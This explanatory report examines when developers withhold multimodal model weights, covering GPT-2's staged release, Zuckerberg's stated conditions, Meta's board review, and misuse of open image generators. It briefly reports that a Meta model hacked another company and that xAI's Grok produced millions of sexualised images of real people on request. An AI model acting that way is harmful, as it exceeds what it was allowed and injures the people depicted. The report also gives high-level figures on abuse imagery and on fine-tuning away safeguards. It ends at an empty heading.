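# When a developer withholds the weights of a multimodal AI model

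## What are the ways to release a multimodal model?

A multimodal AI model handles more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text together with images, audio or video. The company that trains such a model can keep it to itself, sell access over the internet, or publish the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Publishing the weights makes it an open-weight model, which anyone who has the weights can run on their own machines and alter. Several large developers publish weights, usually free of charge, and some of them have named circumstances in which they would stop. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, named such circumstances in April 2024 and gave image generation as an example of something the company might withhold.

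That example makes sense only because a multimodal model comes apart into pieces, and a developer can hand out each piece on different terms.

### The parts of a model

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines a model as an architecture (the plan of the calculation), the weights (the numbers set during training), and the code that runs it. The architecture and code are often already public. Arguments about release are mostly about the weights, because training them is the expensive part.

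A multimodal model cannot always produce every type of data it accepts. Many have images as an input modality but only text as an output modality, so they can answer questions about a photograph but cannot generate images. *Skywork UniPic 2.0* (2025), a paper on adding image generation to such models, describes their output as "primarily text".

A simplified model that both takes in and produces images has three main parts. An image encoder turns pixels into lists of numbers, and a small adapter called a projector converts those lists into a form that the language model can process alongside words. The language model does most of the processing and produces its answer piece by piece, in units called tokens. An image decoder then turns some of that output back into pixels. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) treats the encoder, projector and language model as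 standard and the decoder as optional. Video models have the same parts, but the decoder must produce many frames that fit together.

According to *MM-LLMs* (2024), another survey, developers generally build a multimodal model from an existing encoder, language model and generator, leaving their weights fixed and training mainly the projectors that join them. A developer can also publish these parts separately. If it leaves out the generator, downloaders get a model that reads pictures and replies in text. If it leaves out the encoder as well, they get an ordinary language model. An encoder published alone is still useful for sorting or searching pictures.

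How completely a developer can withhold image generation while releasing the rest of a model depends on the model's design. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes two common designs. In Qwen-Image and some others, the language model passes its output to a separate diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Withholding the diffusion model withholds image generation. In Emu3, Janus and Meta's Chameleon, the language model itself predicts image tokens, and a decoder only converts them into a picture. Withholding the decoder blocks this last step, but much of the ability to compose an image presumably remains in the published weights.

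Outsiders can also build a replacement for a missing decoder. *Argus-Unified* (2026) starts from a model that could already read images and write text. It adds an image decoder, new projectors and a component that converts the encoder's output into image tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and it uses 9.7 million pairs of images and text for joint training. This takes substantial work, but a research group can do it. Withholding the decoder therefore slows people down, and how much protection it gives depends on how good their substitute is.

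### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places generative systems from 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release doesn't fit well as a level because it is a schedule for moving along the scale, and it can end at any point. Developers can also vet users ("gating") at several levels. The table below therefore omits staged release and gives vetted testers their own row.

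| Form of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or samples that the developer picked | Monitor, change or shut down everything |
| Selected testers | Use of the model by vetted people, usually on the developer's servers | Log use, change the model, cut off a tester |
| Public website or app | Prompts in, outputs out | Log and filter requests, change or withdraw the model |
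| Paid programming interface (API) | Automated queries, sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's servers | All of the above, plus caps on each customer's volume |
| Licensed download | The weights, to run and alter | Choose who gets the first copies; sue those who break the licence |
| Full publication | Weights, code and training data | Publish newer versions and warnings |

(Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves.)

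A developer loses the most control when it goes from offering a model through an API to letting people download it. While the model stays on the developer's servers, every request passes through them, and the developer can shut off access. In 2022, Meta released a public demo of its language model Galactica and took it down within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. Control is incomplete even when the developer hosts the model. Solaiman notes that users share passwords and screens, and that attackers need only queries to exploit some systems.

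Vetted downloads leak more easily, because researchers in the same circles pass files to one another. Stability AI planned to release a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

A developer can release different parts of a multimodal model in different ways. For example, it might offer the language model and image encoder for download but keep the image generator behind an API, where it can check every request for a picture. This partial release lets the developer treat one output modality as riskier than the rest.

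Solaiman found that large companies had been moving towards the closed end of the scale, especially with their more powerful models. Release practices are more mixed now. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a capability index for 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight.

### Why publication is final

Once other people have copied a model's weights, their copies will keep working even if the developer deletes the original. Releasing a corrected version does not replace the faulty copies. As Solaiman points out, the owner of a downloadable model cannot fully monitor what people do with it, which makes a licence hard to enforce, and lawsuits are slow and costly. Users can also weaken or switch off content filters that came with the model. Astral Codex Ten's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the drawback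 of open weights as the loss of any "possibility of gatekeeping".

The largest models will not run on ordinary computers, but this only weakly limits the use of open-weight models, because people who lack the hardware can pay a third party to host one. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists this option among the advantages of open weights.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so when the harm is uncertain, a developer has reason to withhold them at first and decide later whether to publish. While the weights are withheld, however, outside researchers learn less about the model, and power over it stays with the few companies able to build such models.

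### Staged release: GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI tried to get the benefits of waiting without all the drawbacks when it released GPT-2, a text-only model. It had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters (roughly, weights). In February it published the smallest and withheld the others. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, identified these applications as fake news, impersonation by email, and automated abuse on social media.

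The rest followed over nine months.

| Date (2019) | Size released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

The timetable was partly an afterthought, since OpenAI moved from withholding the model to a "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review. Language researchers' first reaction had been mostly hostile. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, recorded their complaints, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only motive for secrecy was publicity.

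OpenAI used the intervals for research. In May it published samples of text from all four sizes, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could train detectors. It also signed agreements with four research institutions, which got either the model itself or a secure interface to it. The agreements limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's, and barred the partner from passing the model on or using it commercially. Each partner also had to report every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

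By November the evidence on whether to release the largest GPT-2 model was mixed. OpenAI reported that people surveyed by Cornell University gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI cited the small gain over the 774-million version as a reason to release the largest model. This reasoning is about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which was too little to rely on by itself. In August OpenAI had written that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better.

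OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this deserves less weight than it usually gets. The monitoring covered public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that it could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals. OpenAI had also publicly released only the smaller models, so the finding was only indirect evidence about the largest one.

A staged release delays access to a model's capabilities only as long as others who can reproduce them also hold back. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student at the Technical University of Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

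GPT-2 handled only text, so OpenAI could stage its release only by model size. Solaiman and colleagues expected some lessons from that release to apply to models that generate images, video and audio, but also expected those models to present new difficulties.

### Open weights and open source

OpenAI's last GPT-2 release included the weights and code, but the company had released only part of the training text. Many companies would call such a model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative would not, at least since October 2024, when its board approved a definition of open source AI.

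Under that definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same test applies to anyone who publishes only the weights and calls them open source. Solaiman described release as a gradient, but the initiative treats a system as either open source or not. Stefano Maffulli, its executive director in 2025, made this point in the talk summarised in *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

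Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo and T5, among others, met it, while Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not, according to the initiative's FAQ in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the initiative asks for.

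A model's licence can also keep it from qualifying. BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built in public, is one of Solaiman's examples of full openness, but the initiative thinks it would probably pass only with different legal terms. BLOOM's licence restricts how people may use the model, while the initiative requires freedom to use a system "for any purpose". A developer that bans harmful uses in its licence therefore loses the label, even if it publishes everything. Commercial limits have the same effect. In *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Gabriel Toscano of Duke University cites a licence for Alibaba's Qwen models that restricts products with more than 100 million active users.

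Users who get only the weights mainly lose the ability to find out why a model behaves as it does. The initiative gives the example of a study of Olmo, a fully documented language model from the research institute Ai2, in which researchers inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise or forget them. Nobody can do this with only the weights. A user who has only an image generator's weights has much the same problem finding out whether the training set contained abusive pictures.

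Some critics find the definition too lax because it allows a developer to describe private data instead of publishing it. The initiative replies that medical records and much copyrighted material cannot lawfully be shared, so a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use the training data. But that second argument also supports a weaker requirement than the initiative wants. Most people who adapt a model fine-tune the weights without using the original data or training code, so by the same reasoning the weights and some code to run them might be enough. The freedom to study is a stronger reason to require more.

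Others reject the AI definition altogether. Amanda Brock, head of the British group OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, told FOSS Force (2025) that they had not changed their minds after a year. Brock thought the older definition was sufficient. Perens said that companies were still calling things open source that were not, and that most AI vendors did not accept the initiative as an authority, Meta being "the most glaring example". The matter is still unsettled. In November 2026 the initiative announced that it had held the first of its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings on the definition's future.

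Meta advertised Llama as open source because developers could use it free of charge under its licence and some of the code was public, Gizmodo reported when the definition came out. When Meta says it will or will not "open source" a model, it generally means publishing the weights under a licence that Meta wrote.

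## What did Zuckerberg say would stop Meta from opening a model?

Mark Zuckerberg named four things that could lead Meta to keep a model's weights private: a kind of output the model can produce, such as images; a large change in what it can do; a harm that Meta cannot mitigate; and a lack of benefit to Meta. He raised them in two interviews published on 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models. His remarks were tentative and he gave no numerical threshold, but he was optimistic that Meta could keep publishing weights for the foreseeable future.

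### The interviews of April 2024

In its *Q&A* with Zuckerberg, The Verge, a technology news site, asked whether he might close a model to win the AI race. He replied that Meta leaned towards opening everything but could not decide about a particular model until that model had finished training and gone through the company's safety processes. He did not think anything Meta or its rivals would work on over the next year came close to posing an existential risk. He named multimodal models as a possible exception, saying that Meta might have less reason "to open-source every modality". He gave the example of image generation and asked, "Especially in an election year, is that a net positive thing to do?" He said Meta was "still thinking through" the answer.

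Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3, $10B models, Caesar Augustus, & 1 GW datacenters*, about a feature that Meta was launching in its chatbot, Meta AI, which drew a picture while the user was still typing the request. So he didn't object to the public generating images with Meta's technology. But he had doubts about publishing the weights, which would leave Meta unable to refuse a request for, say, a fake photograph of a candidate.

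Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would not open a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that opening it would be irresponsible. He was "very inclined" to think open release was good for Meta and for other developers, but he had not "committed to releasing every single thing that we do".

Patel asked for an example of such a change. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. He said any product can behave badly, and that is acceptable as long as the company can mitigate it. For instance, Meta had spent a lot of time trying to stop Llama 2 from helping people commit violence. The question for him was "what things would we not be able to mitigate after it shows that". He compared the problem to social media, where Meta had identified 18 or 19 categories of harm and built AI systems to detect them. He thought researchers would eventually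 sort the harms of AI models in a similar way.

Patel objected that people who have the weights can fine-tune the safeguards away and get help with, for example, a dangerous biology experiment. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue and said some people acting in bad faith would "try to strip out all the bad stuff". He suggested that developers could also leave certain knowledge out of a model's training. But he was more worried about one untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everyone else.

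Another of Zuckerberg's answers to Patel helps explain his election-year remark in The Verge. When Patel asked about models that deceive their developers, Zuckerberg said the deception he worried about most was people generating misinformation and spreading it through Meta's networks. He said governments that try to interfere in elections get better at it every year, though he thought Meta was "at least winning that arms race currently".

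Patel also asked whether Meta would open a totally safe model that had cost ten billion dollars to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said, so safety alone would not guarantee release. Meta had published its server designs and saved billions of dollars when the industry adopted them, but it had never published the code for Instagram. Zuckerberg said that opening a model would be a harder economic decision if it became "more of the product itself".

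Near the end, Patel said he wished Meta had a written framework, as some other developers did, naming concrete findings that would rule out opening a model. Zuckerberg called this a "fair point on the existential risk side". He said Meta was concentrating on harms people were already suffering, such as fraud and violence, and he did not offer to write such a framework.

Zuckerberg did not treat the combination of text, images and video as a threshold in either interview, his 2025 letter or his 2026 essay. In April 2024, the three came up together as a goal. Goldman (2024), in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model, today's generative AI landscape*, reported that Meta wanted its most capable Llama 3 models to take in and produce all three. Zuckerberg described a similar plan to Patel, with photos and text first and video later.

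According to Goldman's article, Meta was still training its largest Llama 3 model, with more than 400 billion parameters, and said it would decide after safety testing whether and how to release it. Fortune initially reported that Meta had already decided to open the model, then corrected the story.

### From 2025 to the August 2026 essay

Meta did publish that model later in 2024. When Zuckerberg returned to the podcast in April 2025, he named no danger that would make Meta withhold one. "We build what we want, and then we open-source it," he told Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. He did say that Behemoth, a forthcoming model of more than 2 trillion parameters, was too big for an ordinary developer to use. He also worried that if Meta stopped publishing its models, other companies might stop publishing theirs, because they might be doing so only to compete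 with Meta. He thought Android had likewise become more closed over the years.

Three months later, on 30 July 2025, he sounded more cautious in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about AI that surpasses people. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a shift and a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

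Zuckerberg told investors on the same day, "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," according to the transcript of the call from Meta (2025). He said the company had always opened some models and kept others closed, and he expected it to go on doing both. But he also said that some models were getting so large that few outsiders could use them, so publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors", and that superintelligence would bring a different set of safety concerns.

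Zuckerberg was right that he had never promised to publish everything. But in 2024 he had told Patel that opening a model gave away no great advantage, especially if other competitive models were available. By July 2025 he saw helping competitors as a reason to hesitate.

On 10 August 2026 he published a much longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) pointed out that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier. Zuckerberg now wrote that the "most dangerous scenario" for keeping AI under human control was that leading developers would train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however much they justified this as responsible. He announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He was conceding that Meta had paused such releases,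 and "some" left it free to withhold other models.

This emphasis differs from 2024, when a jump in capability was a reason to hold a model back. The two positions are compatible, because a company that sells access to a model without publishing the weights is not exactly keeping it for itself. In the essay, Zuckerberg did not withdraw any of his earlier conditions or mention image generation.

### Could anyone tell whether Meta had broken its conditions?

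| Reason to withhold | What outsiders can check | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| An output modality, such as images | Whether the published model produces images | Nothing yet, because Zuckerberg only said that Meta was considering it |
| A qualitative change in capability | Test scores, but not which score amounts to a change in kind | Opening a model that Meta itself felt was irresponsible to open |
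| A harm that Meta cannot mitigate | Whether safeguards fail against harms that someone has thought to test | Opening a model despite knowing of such a harm |
| No benefit to Meta | Very little, since Meta's costs and savings are mostly internal | Opening a model that does not help Meta |

The rule about output modalities would be the easiest to check if Meta adopted it, because anyone who downloads a model can find out whether it generates images. The Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025 take in text and images but produce only text and code, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). That fits Zuckerberg's doubts about image generation but does not show that they were the cause, since Meta may not have trained these models to generate images.

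He was less clear about which modalities he had in mind. He did not tell The Verge whether video or audio generation worried him as much as images. He also used the word "modality" loosely. He told Patel that understanding people's emotions was "its own whole modality", though he admitted it might just be a specialised kind of image or video.

There is no obvious way to measure Zuckerberg's reason for hesitating over image generation. Deciding whether an open image generator is "net positive" requires weighing its value to artists and designers against the harm from fakes, and nobody has a common unit for comparing them.

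Whether it is an election year is also an odd test for releasing weights, because published weights can't be recalled. A generator that Meta opened in 2025 would still have been available for the US midterms of November 2026. Waiting could still be worthwhile if it gave platforms time to prepare. Zuckerberg did not make that argument, which was part of OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-2 in stages.

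Zuckerberg also told Patel that AI would improve progressively, and that he did not believe in "a single threshold of intelligence". Tests might therefore miss a qualitative change in capability. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, Meta could open a long series of them without noticing such a change, and eventually open a model that it would have withheld if the same capabilities had arrived in one jump.

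The best candidate for such a change may be the self-improvement that Zuckerberg described in the July 2025 letter. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and he called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". On the investor call he gave the example of teams at Meta that had adapted Llama 4, whose weights were already public, to build agents that could help improve the Facebook algorithm. He called this "fairly profound". He did not say whether it was the kind of change he had meant in 2024, and nobody outside Meta could show that it was, because his condition also depends on what Meta feels is responsible.

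The condition about mitigation is more useful because it concerns the harm left after a developer has done what it can. Its meaning depends on which safeguards count. If only those inside the model count, Patel's objection is serious, because users can remove them and Zuckerberg agreed that some would. If defences elsewhere also count, far fewer harms will meet the condition.

When Zuckerberg talked to Patel about misinformation and election interference, he seemed to count the detection systems on Meta's own networks as a remedy. Those systems do nothing about a fake video on another company's network. They are also of limited use on WhatsApp because, as he noted in the Meta essay, end-to-end encryption keeps messages private.

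Timing is another weakness in the comparison with social media. Zuckerberg said that the possible harms were too many to list in advance, and that Meta had learned its categories of harm from experience. This works tolerably well on a social network, where the company can build a detector after a new kind of abuse appears. But if Meta has to watch people use an open-weight model to learn which harms it cannot mitigate, it will learn too late to withhold the weights.

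He took a similar approach to biological and chemical weapons in the August 2026 essay. He wrote that misuse of this kind had been rare, perhaps because there was little money in it, and that developers should adjust their strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Once a model's weights are public, developers can apply that adjustment only to later models.

Meta can measure the benefit to itself better than any of the other conditions, but almost entirely in private. Zuckerberg roughly calculated for Patel that Meta would save billions of dollars if outside developers found a way to run models 10% more cheaply. Meta's Llama licence is a middle course between opening a model and withholding it. Companies with more than 700 million users must reach an agreement with Meta first, which prevents the big cloud providers from reselling the model without a deal. Outsiders can read the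 licence, but they cannot see at what point opening a model would stop benefiting Meta. A company that withholds a model for commercial reasons can also say it is being cautious, and that would be hard to disprove.

### The directors' new role

In 2024 Meta decided whether all these conditions were met, and in practice Zuckerberg largely made that decision. He acknowledged in the 2026 essay that the chief executives of all the leading AI developers had "extensive authority over model releases". He wrote that no one, himself included, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how companies deploy superintelligence. Meta would therefore give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

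Meta's board already had some responsibility for AI. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024), which took effect six weeks after the two interviews, required a committee to "assist the Board" with product compliance, including the development of AI. In its annual proxy statement to shareholders in April 2026, Meta (2026) described a risk and strategy committee that oversees the company's main business risks. The August change goes further because the directors have to approve the criteria themselves. If they use that power well, they could make Meta define "qualitative change" before it trains a model. Zuckerberg declined to define the term when Patel asked.

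Zuckerberg did not say whether Meta would publish the criteria, or whether they would be stricter for open weights than for a chatbot that Meta can switch off. He also did not say whether the review must happen before release, and a later review would be too late for open weights.

On the day the essay came out, Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) reported that Meta was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta "is implementing" the new structure, so it is unclear whether the directors had approved any criteria by then.

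According to Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, a new committee of independent directors has the power to stop a release, but its independence is limited because Zuckerberg's special shares let him effectively decide who sits on the board. He holds about 61% of the votes with less than 14% of the equity. Heath calls the committee a "meaningful internal check" and thinks the test will be whether it can stop a release when commercial pressure is greatest. That seems right, though outsiders might never hear of a release the committee prevented.

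The directors' new power also covers only safety. They can make it harder for Meta to open a dangerous model, but Zuckerberg and his managers still decide whether to open a safe one. The essay mentions no power for the directors to question a decision to withhold a model because publishing it would help competitors, or to require Meta to open a model that meets every criterion.

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that competition and legal liability gave companies enough reason to act on safety individually, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). He also left it to each company to make sure its own technology was safe, ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He cited Meta's delay of Muse's rollout for extra checks and its use of outside evaluators as evidence of the company's care,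 according to Kanchwala in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*.

Liability is a weaker incentive for a developer that releases a model's weights than for one that hosts the model, because harm is harder to trace back to the developer when someone else has altered the model and run it elsewhere.

Two weeks later, after a lunch with President Trump on 29 September, he said that the heads of several large technology companies had agreed on internal risk assessments and outside audits, and that each company's board would review the auditors' reports. B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, lists leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those at the lunch. Outside auditors could give Meta's directors independent evidence about a model, which they otherwise lack because their information comes from the managers who want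 to release it.

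## What do image and video abilities add to the risk of open weights?

Generating images and understanding them carry different risks. When Zuckerberg named a modality that Meta might withhold, he meant image generation. Patel worried about a model that interprets images and could, for example, examine a failed laboratory experiment and suggest a fix. People have already used image generators to do a great deal of harm, mostly to women and girls, and publishing the weights makes some of it harder to stop. Image understanding could help someone make a biological weapon, but the evidence for that is less direct.

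### What a downloaded generator allows

A company that hosts an image generator can filter requests and images and ban users, but it loses that control over anyone who downloads the weights. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) note in *Deepfakes on Demand* that output filters often make fake intimate images harder to produce with closed models but often fail with open ones.

People who download a model can also fine-tune it to draw one particular person. A general image generator may have learned from thousands of photographs of a film star but probably from none of a user's classmate. Most people use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to load alongside them. LoRA runs on consumer hardware, and Hawkins and colleagues found creators who had needed only about 20 photographs, a number that many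 people have posted of themselves on social media.

Open weights also make it optional to mark where a picture came from. A hosting company can add a hidden watermark or label to everything its generator produces, but people who run the generator themselves can skip that step. Some traces are left unintentionally. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that a picture's file sometimes names the model that made it. Offenders can often strip this information out.

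Text models lose the same protections as image and video models when a developer publishes their weights, but images and videos can do harm more directly. Dangerous instructions do nothing until somebody acts on them, which may take skill, money and materials. A realistic sexual picture of a real person can humiliate or frighten her as soon as anyone sees it, and the person who made it only has to send it.

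### Fake pictures of real people

Hawkins and colleagues measured how common these adapted models are. They searched two public sites where people share models, Civitai and Hugging Face, and studied the models' names, tags, descriptions and download counts. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images.

Researchers found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", a tag creators use almost exclusively for models that produce realistic pictures of a real person. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. By December 2024, creators were adding almost 2,400 a month. Many of the subjects were not widely known. More than a thousand of the models carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

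The researchers then manually sorted about 15,000 adapted versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image generators. Roughly 2,000 of these depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent.

Download counts measure demand for such models but not how people use them. One download might lead to no pictures or to thousands, and not all of the pictures will be sexual. Only 14.5% of the Celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had a more explicit one. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that creators hide their intentions because Civitai forbids sexual pictures of real people. That is plausible, since 14 of the 100 most popular models depicted performers in sexual films, but the number of models made for sexual images is still unknown. The study also excludes privately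 shared models.

A fairly small group supplies most of these models. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a Celebrity model, half had uploaded only one. The other 1,400 or so uploaded 96% of the total, including one person who uploaded 975. The sites could therefore remove many of these models by banning a modest number of users.

Sites that host adapted models have shown that they can enforce a rule when they want to. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model meant for realistic pictures of children. So these sites can still restrict misuse after the original developer has given up control. But people can go elsewhere when one site turns them away. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts found 202 models for making abuse imagery, some of which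 reproduced the faces of known victims.

Most adapted models are unrelated to these risks. About 93% of the adapted versions of Stable Diffusion and 71% of those of Flux depicted no identifiable person, and under 5% in each family openly advertised sexual content. People use image generators in architecture, animation, teaching and advertising.

### Abuse images and the arrival of video

Offenders take up new modalities quickly. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts identified 3,443 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 the year before. They put 65% of these in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Offenders are also adding AI-made sound, which makes the videos more realistic.

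The overall total grew much more slowly. The Internet Watch Foundation counted 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). That implies the number of still images fell by roughly a third, from about 7,000 in 2024, when there were almost no videos, to about 4,600 in 2025. Some offenders may have switched from still images to video, though the analysts may also have looked in different places.

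The fall reversed in the first half of 2026, when the foundation assessed 6,310 AI-made still images, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025, as bdnews24 reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). In the same six months, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may not involve AI, the report adds.

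These figures cover only what people found or reported, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size. The foundation says much of the material stays on offline devices or moves through encrypted networks, where its analysts cannot see it.

The foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for these offenders because such systems run locally, accept any request and have no meaningful moderation. It estimates that open models are several months behind hosted ones and that the gap is narrowing. If so, offenders will soon be able to do on their own computers whatever the best hosted video generators can do now.

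Many AI-generated pictures of child sexual abuse draw on images of real victims. Offenders have trained LoRA files on images of a woman, now in her twenties, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. Anyone can download those files for free and use them to make new scenes of her abuse. The foundation points to this use of real victims' images in reply to people who argue that a wholly synthetic picture has no victim. Some people also argue that such pictures might substitute for real abuse, but the foundation says there is no evidence for this.

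### Grok, a hosted generator

Keeping a generator's weights private does not by itself prevent this kind of abuse. Newswav reported that on 29 December 2025 the social network X introduced a feature for altering real photographs with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Users told Grok to undress the women in photographs or pose them sexually, and it posted the results on X. At the peak, people used Grok to undress others thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

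The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days (*Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, 2026). Its reporters used one AI model to find the images that contained women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample to reach an estimate of about 3 million images (figures reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Computer Weekly reported that a third group, AI Forensics, studied posts that mentioned Grok.

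| Who counted | What they examined | Dates | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images | 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images | 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| AI Forensics | Images from 50,000 posts | 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |

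The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. Image-classification software cannot tell whether the people shown consented, so some unknown share of these images may have been consensual. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and used them to estimate a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone could put the true total about a fifth above or below that estimate.

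X could change the service after launching it. It limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, more than two weeks after the launch. Outsiders could also put pressure on the company. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and kept it open after the company said it had added safeguards. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper that maps the technologies behind fake intimate images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. Apple can't put that pressure on someone who runs a downloaded generator at home.

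Because the companies hosted the models, they could have prevented the abuse, but they did not act in time. If xAI had published the image generator's weights, it could not have stopped the abuse even in mid-January.

The totals do not show whether hosted or open generators do more harm. The Grok figures are counts of images, while Hawkins and colleagues counted downloads of models, each of which can produce any number of images. Researchers could count Grok's images only because Grok posted them publicly.

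Hosted and open generators also seem to suit different abusers. Grok took no skill to use and was already part of a social network, so people could join in on a whim, but more committed offenders avoid it. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts have seen dark-web users warn one another against hosted tools, including Grok's image generator, because they fear that the provider keeps records that could identify them. Some forums ban members who try such tools. This is good evidence that hosting deters people who have a lot to hide, but only if they believe that someone is monitoring them.

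### Elections

Zuckerberg himself worried about elections, where the argument for withholding a generator is weaker. A fake intimate picture can do harm even if only a dozen classmates see it, but a political fake has to reach many voters and persuade some of them. It therefore usually spreads through social networks and news organisations, where people can label it, remove it or show that it is false. These defences are imperfect, but they do not depend on who has the weights.

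Forgers can also put a false caption on a real photograph, which costs nothing and may mislead people just as well as a generated image.

Withholding an image generator would least hinder the governments that seemed to concern Zuckerberg most. He told Patel that these governments have "cutting edge technology", so they could probably build or obtain a generator without Meta's help. Withholding it would mostly hinder amateurs and small campaigns, who could still do some harm with one in a local race that few journalists cover.

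It is also hard to determine how a fake affected an election. Researchers can count the AI-made pictures in circulation, but the count includes jokes and flattering pictures of candidates that nobody mistakes for photographs. A fake seen by millions may have reached mostly people who had already decided how to vote. Even if researchers measured only a small effect, one well-timed fake could still matter in a close contest.

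Voice generators may be the more serious problem. An audio recording has no hands, shadows or visible background to inspect, and a fake that appears the night before a vote leaves little time to check it. A copied voice can also be used over the telephone, where no platform reviews it. This makes it useful for fraud as well, since a caller can sound like someone's relative or employer and ask them for money.

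### What image understanding adds

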